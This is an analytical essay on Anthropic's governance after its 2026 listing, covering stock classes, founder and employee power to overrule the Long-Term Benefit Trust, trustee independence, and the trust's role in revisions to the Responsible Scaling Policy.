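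If the trustees instead approved everything without reading it, they would be failing in their duty to the public, but the public could not sue. The company could sue, but its executives would have little reason to complain about trustees who never blocked them. A group of safety-minded stockholders might step in if it had held enough shares for long enough. At OpenAI, public officials apply some of this pressure. Fried told Gioino that state attorneys general require OpenAI's non-profit foundation to focus on safety and security.

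## Who can overrule the trust under the 2026 stock-market listing?

Anthropic's co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the October 2026 filing. The founders' votes alone are not enough, and public investors have almost no prospect of overruling it without the founders. Critics used to worry about a supermajority of stockholders, but since the listing the trustees have had more reason to worry about the co-founders and employees.

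### How Anthropic introduced the new structure

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve special stock that would give seven co-founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced the offering of 980 million shares the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on November 19, and the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, according to Revell's (2026) *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

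Among the filing's 33 exhibits, Rijo lists the Trust Agreement as Exhibit 99.1 and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2.

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the final prospectus says that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei. This notice gives a founder the chance to object before the appointment, but not the power to veto it.

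### What holders of each class can vote on

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which it summarises on the cover of the October filing. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds details about the holders.

| Class | Who holds it | What they can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share; all Class A holders together have 49.9% | Yes |
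| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

General matters, on which the trust has no vote, include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Because the founders in turn have no vote on the trust's four seats, Popular AI warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. Between them, the trust and the Founder LLC elect the whole board.

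According to Zinner, one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own authority. Whoever gives the approval could deny the trustees a majority by rejecting their candidates, without changing the trust. If the founders or directors loyal to them held that power, rejecting candidates would be a much simpler way to restrain the trustees than overruling them.

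### Who controls the founders' votes?

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. The seven members decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, and Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can therefore control it.

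Several of the seven have made decisions the trust is supposed to check. Dario Amodei approves Risk Reports as CEO. McCandlish was the first Responsible Scaling Officer, and Kaplan took over from him in October 2024.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. The seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, so this would happen only if one abstained or had left.

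A rough calculation shows how little other stockholders can do when the founders agree. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares with a claim on profits. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of these as Class N stock, and other partners hold some more. That leaves roughly 11 billion Class A shares, of which each founder owns about 240 million. If everyone votes, the general vote looks like this:

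| Voters | Class A shares | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC, through Class F | None | 50.1% |
| The seven founders, through their own shares | 1.68 billion | 7.6% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | 5.1% |
| All other Class A holders | 8.19 billion | 37.2% |

Suppose an investor nominates a director who promises to release models faster, and every Class A holder except the founders supports the nominee. The nominee gets 42.3% of the vote and loses. If instead the founders split, with three opposed, three in favour and one abstaining, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes and the nominee wins easily. In either case, the vote would fill only one of the three general seats and could not remove a director whom the trust had elected.

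### How could founders and employees overrule the trust?

The founders can't abolish the trust's powers with their 50.1% alone. Under Delaware law, the board must approve an amendment to the certificate of incorporation before stockholders vote on it, and most directors should be the trust's choices. A class of stock also generally votes separately on an amendment that would harm its powers, and the trust holds all the Class T stock.

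An override therefore almost certainly has to come from a rule the trust accepted in advance, either in the Trust Agreement or in the terms of the Class T stock. This fits loops's finding that the September certificate gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. It also fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders need the employees, who have a class of voting stock for the first time.

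The filing's cover does not list the matters on which Class E holders can vote. Popular AI describes them as "specified protections", which suggests that the employees' main role is to consent to changes in the company's safeguards, including the trust. If so, the founders could propose to weaken the trust but would need the employees' consent, and the employees could not act against the trustees on their own initiative.

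Neither the cover nor Mowshowitz's list of main takeaways gives the size of the vote that founders and employees would need for an override, which is an important omission. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers and thresholds, 5,000 employees have one Class E vote each, and four of the seven founders have already agreed to an override.

| Share of employees' votes required | Votes needed | Employees who could block it by refusing |
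|---|---|---|
| More than half | 2,501 | 2,500 |
| Two-thirds | 3,334 | 1,667 |
| 85% | 4,250 | 751 |

A high threshold would let a committed minority of employees keep the trust from being overruled in an ordinary disagreement, but it might not help in a crisis. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 90% of the staff signed the letter demanding his return. The same level of support at Anthropic for overruling the trust would meet any of these thresholds.

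Founders and employees might be able to replace the trustees, reduce the number of directors the trustees elect, or end the trust. None of these would directly reverse a decision by the trustees to withhold approval for a Risk Report. But new trustees could grant the approval, and a board that the trust no longer controlled could remove the approval rule from the RSP.

Anthropic has considered that the Class T stock might disappear or pass to someone else. Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new holder did not share Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions would be a poor substitute for the trust because they let directors put safety first but rarely require them to.

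### What happens when founders sell or leave?

The founders can sell or give away most of their stock without losing control. According to Lichtenberg, each can give up 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In the example, this would cut the votes from their own shares from 7.6% to about 1.5%, but they would still have 51.6% with Class F. Issuing more Class A stock would not dilute the Class F vote.

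Donated shares do not always become independent votes. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The Public Benefit Fund received about 5% of the company but cannot vote on general matters because it holds Class N stock.

Founder departures matter more than share sales. The Class F share lapses only after the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Until then, each departure would leave control with fewer people. With three founders left, two could cast 50.1% of the general vote, and if the Amodeis were among the three, the two siblings could do so alone. Ties would also become more likely, and with four founders left, a two-two split would leave the decision to Class A holders.

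Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. It would still elect most of the board, and its Class T stock does not expire. Class A holders would then have the entire general vote and would elect the other three directors.

At that point, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace all the directors in one year. At Anthropic, the arrangement would slow investors trying to take the three general seats.

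A staggered board could also slow down the trustees. When a company has one, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Disagreeing with the trustees about a model's safety would not be cause. If Anthropic's certificate makes no exception for Class T directors, the trust would lose its ability to replace them quickly just as it became the most powerful body in the company.

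### Can public investors do anything to the trust?

Public investors can't elect or remove trustees or Class T directors. They also can't reach a majority of the general vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority, because all Class A shares together have only 49.9%. Anthropic warns in its filing's risk factors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote or a director's election, "regardless of how they vote".

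At an ordinary listed company, an activist investor might buy a few percent of the stock, nominate directors and persuade large funds to support them. Management often compromises before a vote to avoid losing board seats. An activist at Anthropic could publish letters and meet the directors, but would have no realistic way to take a seat from the trust or the founders.

The exceptions are narrow. Class A holders would decide a general vote if the founders deadlocked, and they could vote as a class on an amendment that harmed their own stock. Some investors could also sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission, or perhaps to enforce the trust's existing rules, but investors could not use any of these powers to rewrite those rules.

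The largest outside investors have even fewer votes. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N stock. If either company sold shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares would generally become Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9%.

Both companies also have influence because they supply computing power and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing. Rijo reports that the exhibits show Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the board withdrew an important model, Anthropic might therefore lose financing as well as sales. Zinner notes that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

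The listing has probably made this kind of pressure easier to resist. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Mowshowitz had already counted $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could therefore pay the roughly $70.7 billion its contracts required in the year after September 30 without new financing, even during a long delay. Google also bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale, giving Anthropic cash that it could otherwise have drawn only under certain conditions.

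Public investors can't vote on the trust, but they could still influence an override through the share price. Many employees own stock, and a fall in its price would reduce their wealth whether or not they agreed with the trustees. If the trust blocked a major release and the shares dropped by a third, the founders would find it easier to win Class E votes for an override.

### Does founder control protect the trust or weaken it?

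Anthropic justifies the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters, in a September story republished by Ya Libnan, said this power insulates the company's leaders from market forces. Anyone who thinks investors are the main danger to the trust has reason to welcome that. If a fund that bought shares in November wants higher revenue by the next quarter, the founders can refuse without fear of losing their positions.

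There is already some evidence that they will use this freedom. Dario Amodei announced the pause in releases of new advanced models ten days after the offering closed, and investors who had paid $83 a share could not stop him.

The trust's job under the RSP is to check the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, not public investors. In a dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release, the trustees' most likely opponents are the founders. Requiring the founders' support for any override gives no protection when the founders want one, and the employees would then be the only obstacle.

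The founders also have a lot of money at stake. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, which would leave about $4 billion after giving away 80%. This doesn't mean they would put profit first, and people who intend to donate most of their fortune may care less about its size than other executives do. But the trustees have no stake in the company so that nobody needs to rely on such judgements about character.

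According to Fortune, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter had preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could stop trustees who went too far, although they did not think it had resolved the tension between mission and profit. If the founders and employees now hold that power, it may serve that purpose less well, because they might keep trustees who were damaging the company but got on well with management, and remove good trustees who opposed management.

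Founder control is fairly common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Employees much less often have a say over a body that elects most of the board. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. The employees' vote is one of the least tested parts of that experiment.

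There is a reasonable case for giving employees this role. Many joined Anthropic because of its commitments on safety, and some understand the models far better than the trustees do. The founders would have to explain to thousands of people why they wanted to overrule the trust, so the attempt would be hard to keep secret. The staff could help correct an obvious mistake by the trustees, or refuse if the founders were being reckless.

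However, employees depend on management for their jobs, and the founders influence who gets hired. Employees who leave for a rival could also lose their Class E stock, which would remove some of the company's critics from the vote. The remaining staff might vote without seeing the evidence that alarmed the trustees. Under the RSP, Anthropic has to give an unredacted Risk Report to only 200 employees, so most of those voting might never have read the full case for a model's safety.

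## How independent are the trustees?

The trustees own no stock in Anthropic and elect their own successors, so they don't gain from a rising share price and the CEO can't replace them if they object to a release. Their independence is less secure in other respects. In August 2026 one trustee left to become an Anthropic executive. The four serving in October had distinguished careers in health, national security, economics and physics, but none specialized in AI safety, so they would need help to judge a disputed test.

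A trustee can be independent in one way and not in another. A trustee who owns no shares may be a friend of the CEO, and even one who has never met the CEO may have to rely on the company's account of what a model can do.

### Who has served on the trust

The trust has five seats, and nine people have held one since 2023. The table shows the position as of October 21, 2026.

| Trustee | Main role when appointed | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
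|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | CEO of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | CEO of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit | 2023 | April 2024 | Became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
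| Kanika Bahl | CEO of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 | Term ended |
| Zach Robinson | Interim CEO of Effective Ventures US, a group of effective altruist projects | 2023 | January 2026 | Term ended |
| Richard Fontaine | CEO of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment and former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 | Became an Anthropic executive |
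| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | |

Matheny and Christiano left for reasons that protected the trust's independence. Christiano joined a government body that tested AI companies' models, and he could hardly have helped oversee one of those companies at the same time. Anthropic (2026) gave no reason for Bahl's and Robinson's departures beyond the end of their terms. Both praised the company's leaders as they left, but people seldom criticise a company in its own announcement, so their statements are weak evidence of how the trust worked.

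The trust has rarely been at full strength. Longterm Wiki (2026) dates Fontaine's appointment to June 7, 2025, about 14 months after Christiano's departure left only three trustees. There were again only three from January to July 2026, and once more between Cuéllar's departure and Stubbs's arrival. The trust had only three members for more than 20 of the 34 months after Matheny left. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, one of the three had been a trustee for about a month. Vacancies leave the remaining trustees with more work and concentrate power, since two of three trustees are a majority of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board.

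### Do the trustees have a financial interest in Anthropic?

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trustees as "compensated only for their time and service" but did not say how much they are paid or by whom. Anthropic is the most likely payer, because the trust's only known asset is its Class T stock, which earns nothing. The Trust Agreement, public since October 2026, is the place to check.

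A trustee's fee of $50,000 a year would hardly influence a former chair of the Federal Reserve, but $1 million might make some trustees anxious to keep their seats. Even then, the other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term, so a well-paid trustee would have more reason to please colleagues than to please the CEO. Cash is also much less of a threat to independence than stock, because a trustee paid in shares would lose money by delaying a profitable model.

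Philanthropy could create a less obvious financial tie. The founders' pledges to give away most of their equity were worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Kahn reports that the company's new Public Benefit Fund, with roughly $70 billion in stock, will also donate to philanthropic organisations. Several trustees have run non-profits that rely at least partly on donations. The head of a health charity may own no Anthropic stock but still hope for a large gift from one of Anthropic's founders, or worry about losing that gift.

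There is no sign that a gift, or the hope of one, has influenced a trustee. But Anthropic's description of the trustees' financial independence covers equity, profits and pay, and omits gifts to their employers. Anthropic could bar the fund from supporting any organisation that a serving trustee leads, and the founders could promise not to give to those organisations either. These restrictions might discourage some good candidates, since a charity's board would be reluctant to give up such a large potential donor. Publicly disclosing any gifts would have a much smaller downside.

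### How close are they to the company's leaders?

Anthropic says the trustees are independent of its management, but it explains this independence only in financial terms. Its rules for the outside experts who review its Risk Reports are stricter because they also exclude people with close personal ties to its staff. It would make sense to hold the trustees, who approve those experts, to at least the same standard.

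Some of the original trustees came from the same small community as the founders. Christiano, for example, was lead author on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an influential paper on training AI with human feedback. His co-authors included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic. In 2023 it would have been hard to find someone with Christiano's expertise who did not know the founders. The more recent trustees come from fields with fewer such connections, so they are probably more independent personally, though they also know less about AI safety.

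Cuéllar's move from overseeing Anthropic's executives to being one of them is the most serious challenge to the trust's independence so far. When he was appointed as a trustee in January 2026, he planned to return to Stanford in July to lead two programmes there. In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

It is unclear when he and Anthropic first discussed the job, and there is no evidence that the prospect affected anything he did as a trustee. He was right to leave the trust once he had accepted. But other trustees now know that their position can lead to a senior job at one of the world's most valuable companies. A trustee who wanted such a job would have a reason to avoid conflict with the people who could offer it.

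Governments often make officials wait before they join a company they used to regulate. Anthropic could promise not to hire trustees until two years after they leave the trust. It would occasionally lose a good recruit, but it has many other people to choose from.

Bernanke's role raises a version of the same concern. Anthropic expects him to contribute to its economic research as well as serve on the trust. Working with the researchers could give him information that doesn't come through the CEO, but it could also make him a colleague of people he is supposed to help oversee. The concern is milder in his case because research on jobs and wages is at least somewhat removed from the decision to release a model.

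### What can the company prevent by being consulted?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to the way a non-profit hospital chooses its directors. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and CEO and consider their views. In early October, loops suspected that unpublished agreements might contain further rules. The final prospectus later mentioned one such rule, a duty to notify a board committee.

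The trustees must consult the company about appointments, but the company cannot veto their choice. Suppose they want to appoint a researcher who has publicly urged Anthropic to stop training larger models. The CEO objects that the researcher might leak confidential plans and warns that staff would speak less openly in briefings. The trustees have to consider these objections but can still appoint the researcher. They might well look for someone less contentious, though, because they rely on the CEO for most of their information. The company can therefore probably dissuade the trustees from appointing someone they only mildly prefer, but not someone they are determined to appoint.

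The trust has good reasons to consult the company. Executives may know about a security problem or a conflict of interest that the trustees have missed, and the trust itself elected at least half of the directors it consults.

When Fontaine joined the trust, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had convinced him the company took AI's implications seriously. It is sensible to meet a company's leaders before agreeing to oversee them, but candidates who came away unimpressed would be less likely to accept, so the process probably favours people who think well of the founders.

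The influence of the board's original selection also fades slowly. Shah is the only remaining trustee whom the board chose, and he has chaired the trust throughout. But the three trustees who elected Fontaine were all the board's original choices, and Fontaine could then vote on later appointments. A group that picks its own successors tends to pick people it gets along with, which can preserve the founders' preferences long after they stop choosing members. It could equally preserve a habit of independence, if the early trustees had one.

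### Do one-year terms protect the trustees?

Morley and colleagues explain that one-year terms make the trustees regularly reassess one another. If a trustee stops attending meetings or grows too close to management, the others can wait for the term to end and choose someone else, without having to prove misconduct.

Most institutions that want independent decision-makers give them long terms. Members of the Federal Reserve's board can serve for 14 years, partly so that a president who dislikes their decisions can't quickly replace them. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but the other trustees control renewals, which makes short terms much less dangerous than they would be if Anthropic's CEO did.

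A trustee who disagrees with the rest risks not being renewed. Suppose one of four trustees keeps asking for external reviews, and management complains about the cost and delay. The other three, tired of the argument, decline to renew her term. Anthropic then announces that her term has ended and thanks her for her service. Outsiders could not tell this from an amicable departure, so the trust could lose its most vigilant member without public controversy.

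Short terms can also make trustees less effective. A newcomer needs time to understand Anthropic's models and its safety policy, and may see only two or three Risk Reports in a year. In practice, some trustees have stayed much longer than a year, with Bahl and Robinson each serving more than two years and Shah more than three so far. Staggered three-year terms would give trustees more security while still letting their colleagues eventually replace a poor one. If the trustees keep one-year terms, they could at least let anyone who leaves publish a statement without the company's approval.

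### Why has the trust moved away from AI safety specialists?

In 2023 Anthropic wanted trustees with a deep understanding of AI's risks and likely development. Christiano was a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and his organisation's evaluation team later became METR. Matheny had long worked on security and catastrophic risks. Robinson, and to a lesser extent Bahl and Shah, had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems, so a trustee from that movement, even one who knew little about machine learning, would be unlikely to dismiss the danger.

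The trust has since chosen a national security expert, a judge, an economist and a physicist, and Anthropic gave reasons for the choices that fit its growing influence. Fontaine, the national security expert, had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, and joined as governments were becoming more interested in AI. Cuéllar, the judge, knew more about AI than his judicial career suggests, since he had helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models.

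In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic described trustees "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", the same four fields Anthropic listed in 2023. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three well. But no trustee since Christiano, who left in April 2024, has been an AI safety researcher, so the description is now somewhat misleading.

This supports Mowshowitz's objection that the trust looks like a body for good governance. If he is also right that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, the trustees will most need technical expertise when those founders are no longer there to provide it.

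There is still a good case for experienced generalists. Whether to release a model depends partly on test results, but also on how much risk is acceptable, whether management is being candid and what rivals will do. Trustees can commission a technical review, but they need confidence of their own to reject a popular CEO's plan, and people with established reputations have less to lose by trying. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) presents Bernanke's appointment as a deliberate signal by a company that relies on its reputation for safety. That reputation would suffer badly if he resigned in protest, which gives him some leverage.

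Bernanke has also overseen companies that knew more about their own risks than he did. The Federal Reserve supervises banks, and its staff have to decide whether to believe a bank's account of its finances. But in May 2007 he said that he expected no significant spillovers from subprime mortgages to the financial system, and the worst financial crisis in decades followed. Experience in oversight therefore does not guarantee that someone will recognise an unfamiliar danger in time.

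Stubbs is probably the best equipped of the four to question a technical report. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. According to Kahn, he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research when an AI model gives different answers to the same question. Safety tests have the same problem, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on another attempt.

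Still, a physicist who is good at spotting weak evidence may not know how AI models behave under testing, or which experiments a company has failed to run. Generalists can ask for a review only if they realise a report needs one. One specialist among the five trustees could alert the others. The trust still had an empty seat after Stubbs joined, and filling it with an experienced AI safety researcher would answer much of Mowshowitz's objection while keeping the advantages of the other appointments.

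### Can the trustees form their own judgement?

The trustees appear to do this work alongside other commitments. Shah and Fontaine run organisations, Stubbs is a professor, and Bernanke has a position at Brookings. At 20 pages an hour, a trustee would need more than nine hours to read the August 2026 Risk Report once, before reading the internal feedback or asking any questions. Anthropic has large teams of specialists working on these subjects full-time.

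It is not clear how much help the trustees have. Fontaine referred to "the LTBT team", which could mean staff or the other trustees. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees don't mention a budget, technical advisers or how many hours it expects them to work. Morley and colleagues also describe an administrative trustee, a trust institution based in Delaware, but its narrow duties keep the trust under Delaware law and it does not help the other trustees assess AI models.

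The trustees have a generous right to ask Anthropic for resources, but using it may reveal their concerns. If they request money for an expert on biological weapons filters, management learns which part of the Risk Report they doubt and could prepare its defence before they have formed a view. Trustees may also hesitate to keep asking the people they are checking for money.

The trustees might also need independent legal advice. Two of the three lawyers who described the trust's design are partners at Wilson Sonsini, and lawyers from the same firm appear on the cover of Anthropic's October filing. That is normal for a company's lawyers, but the trustees' interests can differ from the company's, especially when the company changes the rules on who can overrule the trustees. It is unclear whether the trustees had their own lawyers during the listing.

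Stein-Perlman warned in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* that the Trust Agreement could unintentionally have left the trust powerless in practice. Trustees with too little time and help could be powerless even if their formal powers were strong. A trustee who can't tell whether a test was adequate will usually have to accept the company's explanation.

A fixed annual budget, paid in advance and controlled by the trustees, would solve much of this problem. They could hire a small technical staff and a lawyer, and get advice without needing the company's agreement each time. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a budget of $10 million a year would equal about 80 minutes of revenue.

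## Have the trustees visibly changed a safety decision?

No public evidence shows that the trustees have changed a safety decision. The strongest candidate is the April 2026 revision of the RSP, which gave them more control over external review. The revision came two weeks after directors they had chosen became a majority of the board, but Anthropic does not appear to have said who asked for the change.

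The trustees were in a much better position to press their views in some cases than in others.

| Date | Decision | Trustees' role under the RSP | Trustees serving | Directors chosen by the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows a security standard | Consulted | 3 | 1 of 4 |
| February 24, 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the unilateral commitment | Consulted | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| April 29, 2026 | Version 3.2 enlarges the trust's role | Consulted | 3 | 4 of 7 |
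| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces delayed training and paused releases | None specified | 4 at last count | 3 of 6 at last count |

### May 2025: a narrower security standard

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without Anthropic's filters, so the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard required protection against theft as well as misuse. Version 2.2 of the RSP explicitly excluded from that standard any theft by a "sophisticated insider", who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights, or by an insider whom a government had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

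The timing looked bad because Anthropic had promised not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, then relaxed the definition of "adequate" just before it had to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the RSP at Anthropic, later gave a more charitable explanation. He wrote that people in the company had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. On his account, the revision cleared up an ambiguity, though in the company's favour and at the last moment.

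The board had to consult the trustees about the revision, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to notify them before acting on a decision to go ahead with a model. The trustees' responses are not public, so an outsider can infer only that any objection failed to stop the change. The trustees might have thought the change sensible, or they might have objected and been overruled, since they had appointed only one of the four directors. They might also have struggled to form a view, because Paul Christiano, their only AI safety researcher, had left 13 months earlier.

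### February 2026: the end of the unilateral commitment

Version 3.0 was a much bigger change because it dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Competitors' behaviour could already excuse Anthropic from that promise, but Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong protections and needed a reason to weaken them. It now starts from weaker protections and will adopt the stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

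The change is clearest in security. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, but it turned the next level, which would protect a model's weights from governments, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. In return, it promised, among other things, to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective protections, if it could do so at a similar cost.

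Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave further reasons:

- He saw no plausible way to secure models against governments within about two years, short of pausing development, perhaps for years, or something close to it.
- He expected a long period in which Anthropic could not show that risks were low but nobody could show that they were high. A company that paused during that period would seem to be crying wolf.
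- He thought some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity.
- He felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had yet made an unreasonable judgement as a result.

Karnofsky knows the policy as well as anyone, but he is hardly neutral, because he was defending his own work and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its directors.

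Williams and Freund criticized the revision, though they agreed that companies face a real collective action problem. They thought an openly declared pause might have alarmed governments into solving it, while a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and then defends going ahead would not. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. They argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby for it harder than it has.

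The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was harsher. He included version 3.0 of the RSP in a list of nine Anthropic actions that seemed at odds with the company's talk of caution (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). In a public reply, Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the nine better but defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility.

The trustees' role in the new policy is unclear. The board had to consult them, but the idea came from the staff, and Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year. Cuéllar had joined the trust only 34 days before the policy appeared, going by Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, whose terms ended that January, may have taken part in earlier discussions. If so, two of the people who knew the draft best had left before the board approved it.

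The trust had chosen three of the board's six directors, so if everyone voted, the revision could not have passed with all three opposed unless the CEO broke the tie. At least one of the three probably supported it. That director may have acted with the trustees' approval or against their advice.

Version 3.0 also removed the trustees' right to see a risk assessment before Anthropic acted on it, and gave them a veto over reports that rely heavily on marginal risk analysis. The trustees may have negotiated for this veto, accepting the end of the pause commitment in exchange for a say over the argument most likely to replace it. The drafters could equally have come up with the veto themselves as a safeguard, and the policy's text would be the same in either case.

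### April 2026: who asked for a stronger trust?

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, so the formal proposal for version 3.2 presumably came from them. This does not show who persuaded management to propose it.

Version 3.2 came 15 days after Vas Narasimhan joined the board. His arrival gave directors chosen by the trust four of the seven votes, enough for the first time to pass or reject a revision without the others. The timing is consistent with the trust having initiated the changes, but Anthropic probably needed more than two weeks to draft them and consult people, so the work may well have begun before he arrived.

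The revision has other plausible origins. It answered a criticism that Williams and Freund had made in March. Karnofsky had called external review potentially very valuable but experimental, and expected Anthropic to keep revising it. Staff could therefore have made the change as a routine update.

The trustees' later conduct does not settle the question. They did not order a review of the August Risk Report, the first full report after they gained the power to do so. If they had fought for that power, one might have expected them to use it then, but METR was examining parts of the report anyway, so they may have thought a second review unnecessary.

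Even if the trustees did ask for version 3.2, they would have changed how Anthropic makes safety decisions without changing a decision about any model. That would still matter, because it would show they can get management to accept limits on itself.

### The trust's commentary in the Public Benefit Report

The trust has had a regular place to comment publicly only since October 2026. Anthropic gave it the closing pages of the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, after the company's assessment of its own progress. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take that progress "on faith", which is a good reason to end the report with comments from a more independent body.

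The report covers far more than model safety. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page lists five "pillars" by which the company defines success. The first is that people can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms. The second is safe practices across the industry, backed by law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and how widely people share in AI's benefits. A trustee could be pleased with the company's work on vaccines and still think it released a particular model too early.

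Praise in such a commentary is weak evidence of influence, since trustees can approve of decisions they had no part in. The commentary also appears in Anthropic's own publication, beside a foreword by one of the executives the trust is supposed to check. Specific criticism would be more informative, and a specific request even more so, because readers could later see whether Anthropic had acted on it. The 2027 edition will be the first chance to compare the trustees' comments with the company's response.

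### November 2026: delayed training and paused releases

The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on November 30 came with two other measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, until January. He also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

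Nothing in the RSP requires the trustees' consent to slow down. They should have known about the company's training plans from their briefings, and they could have urged a delay there or through the directors they chose. In the essay's introduction, where Amodei explains why he favours slowing down, he does not mention the trust. He writes that AI has begun to surpass people in one field after another, and that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He presents Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of its belief in five principles for legislation:

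- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the company;
- limits on how fast AI may improve itself;
- control over the pace of the most advanced AI.

None of the five addresses who elects a company's board. That may be because Amodei is proposing rules for every developer, and few of them have anything like the trust.

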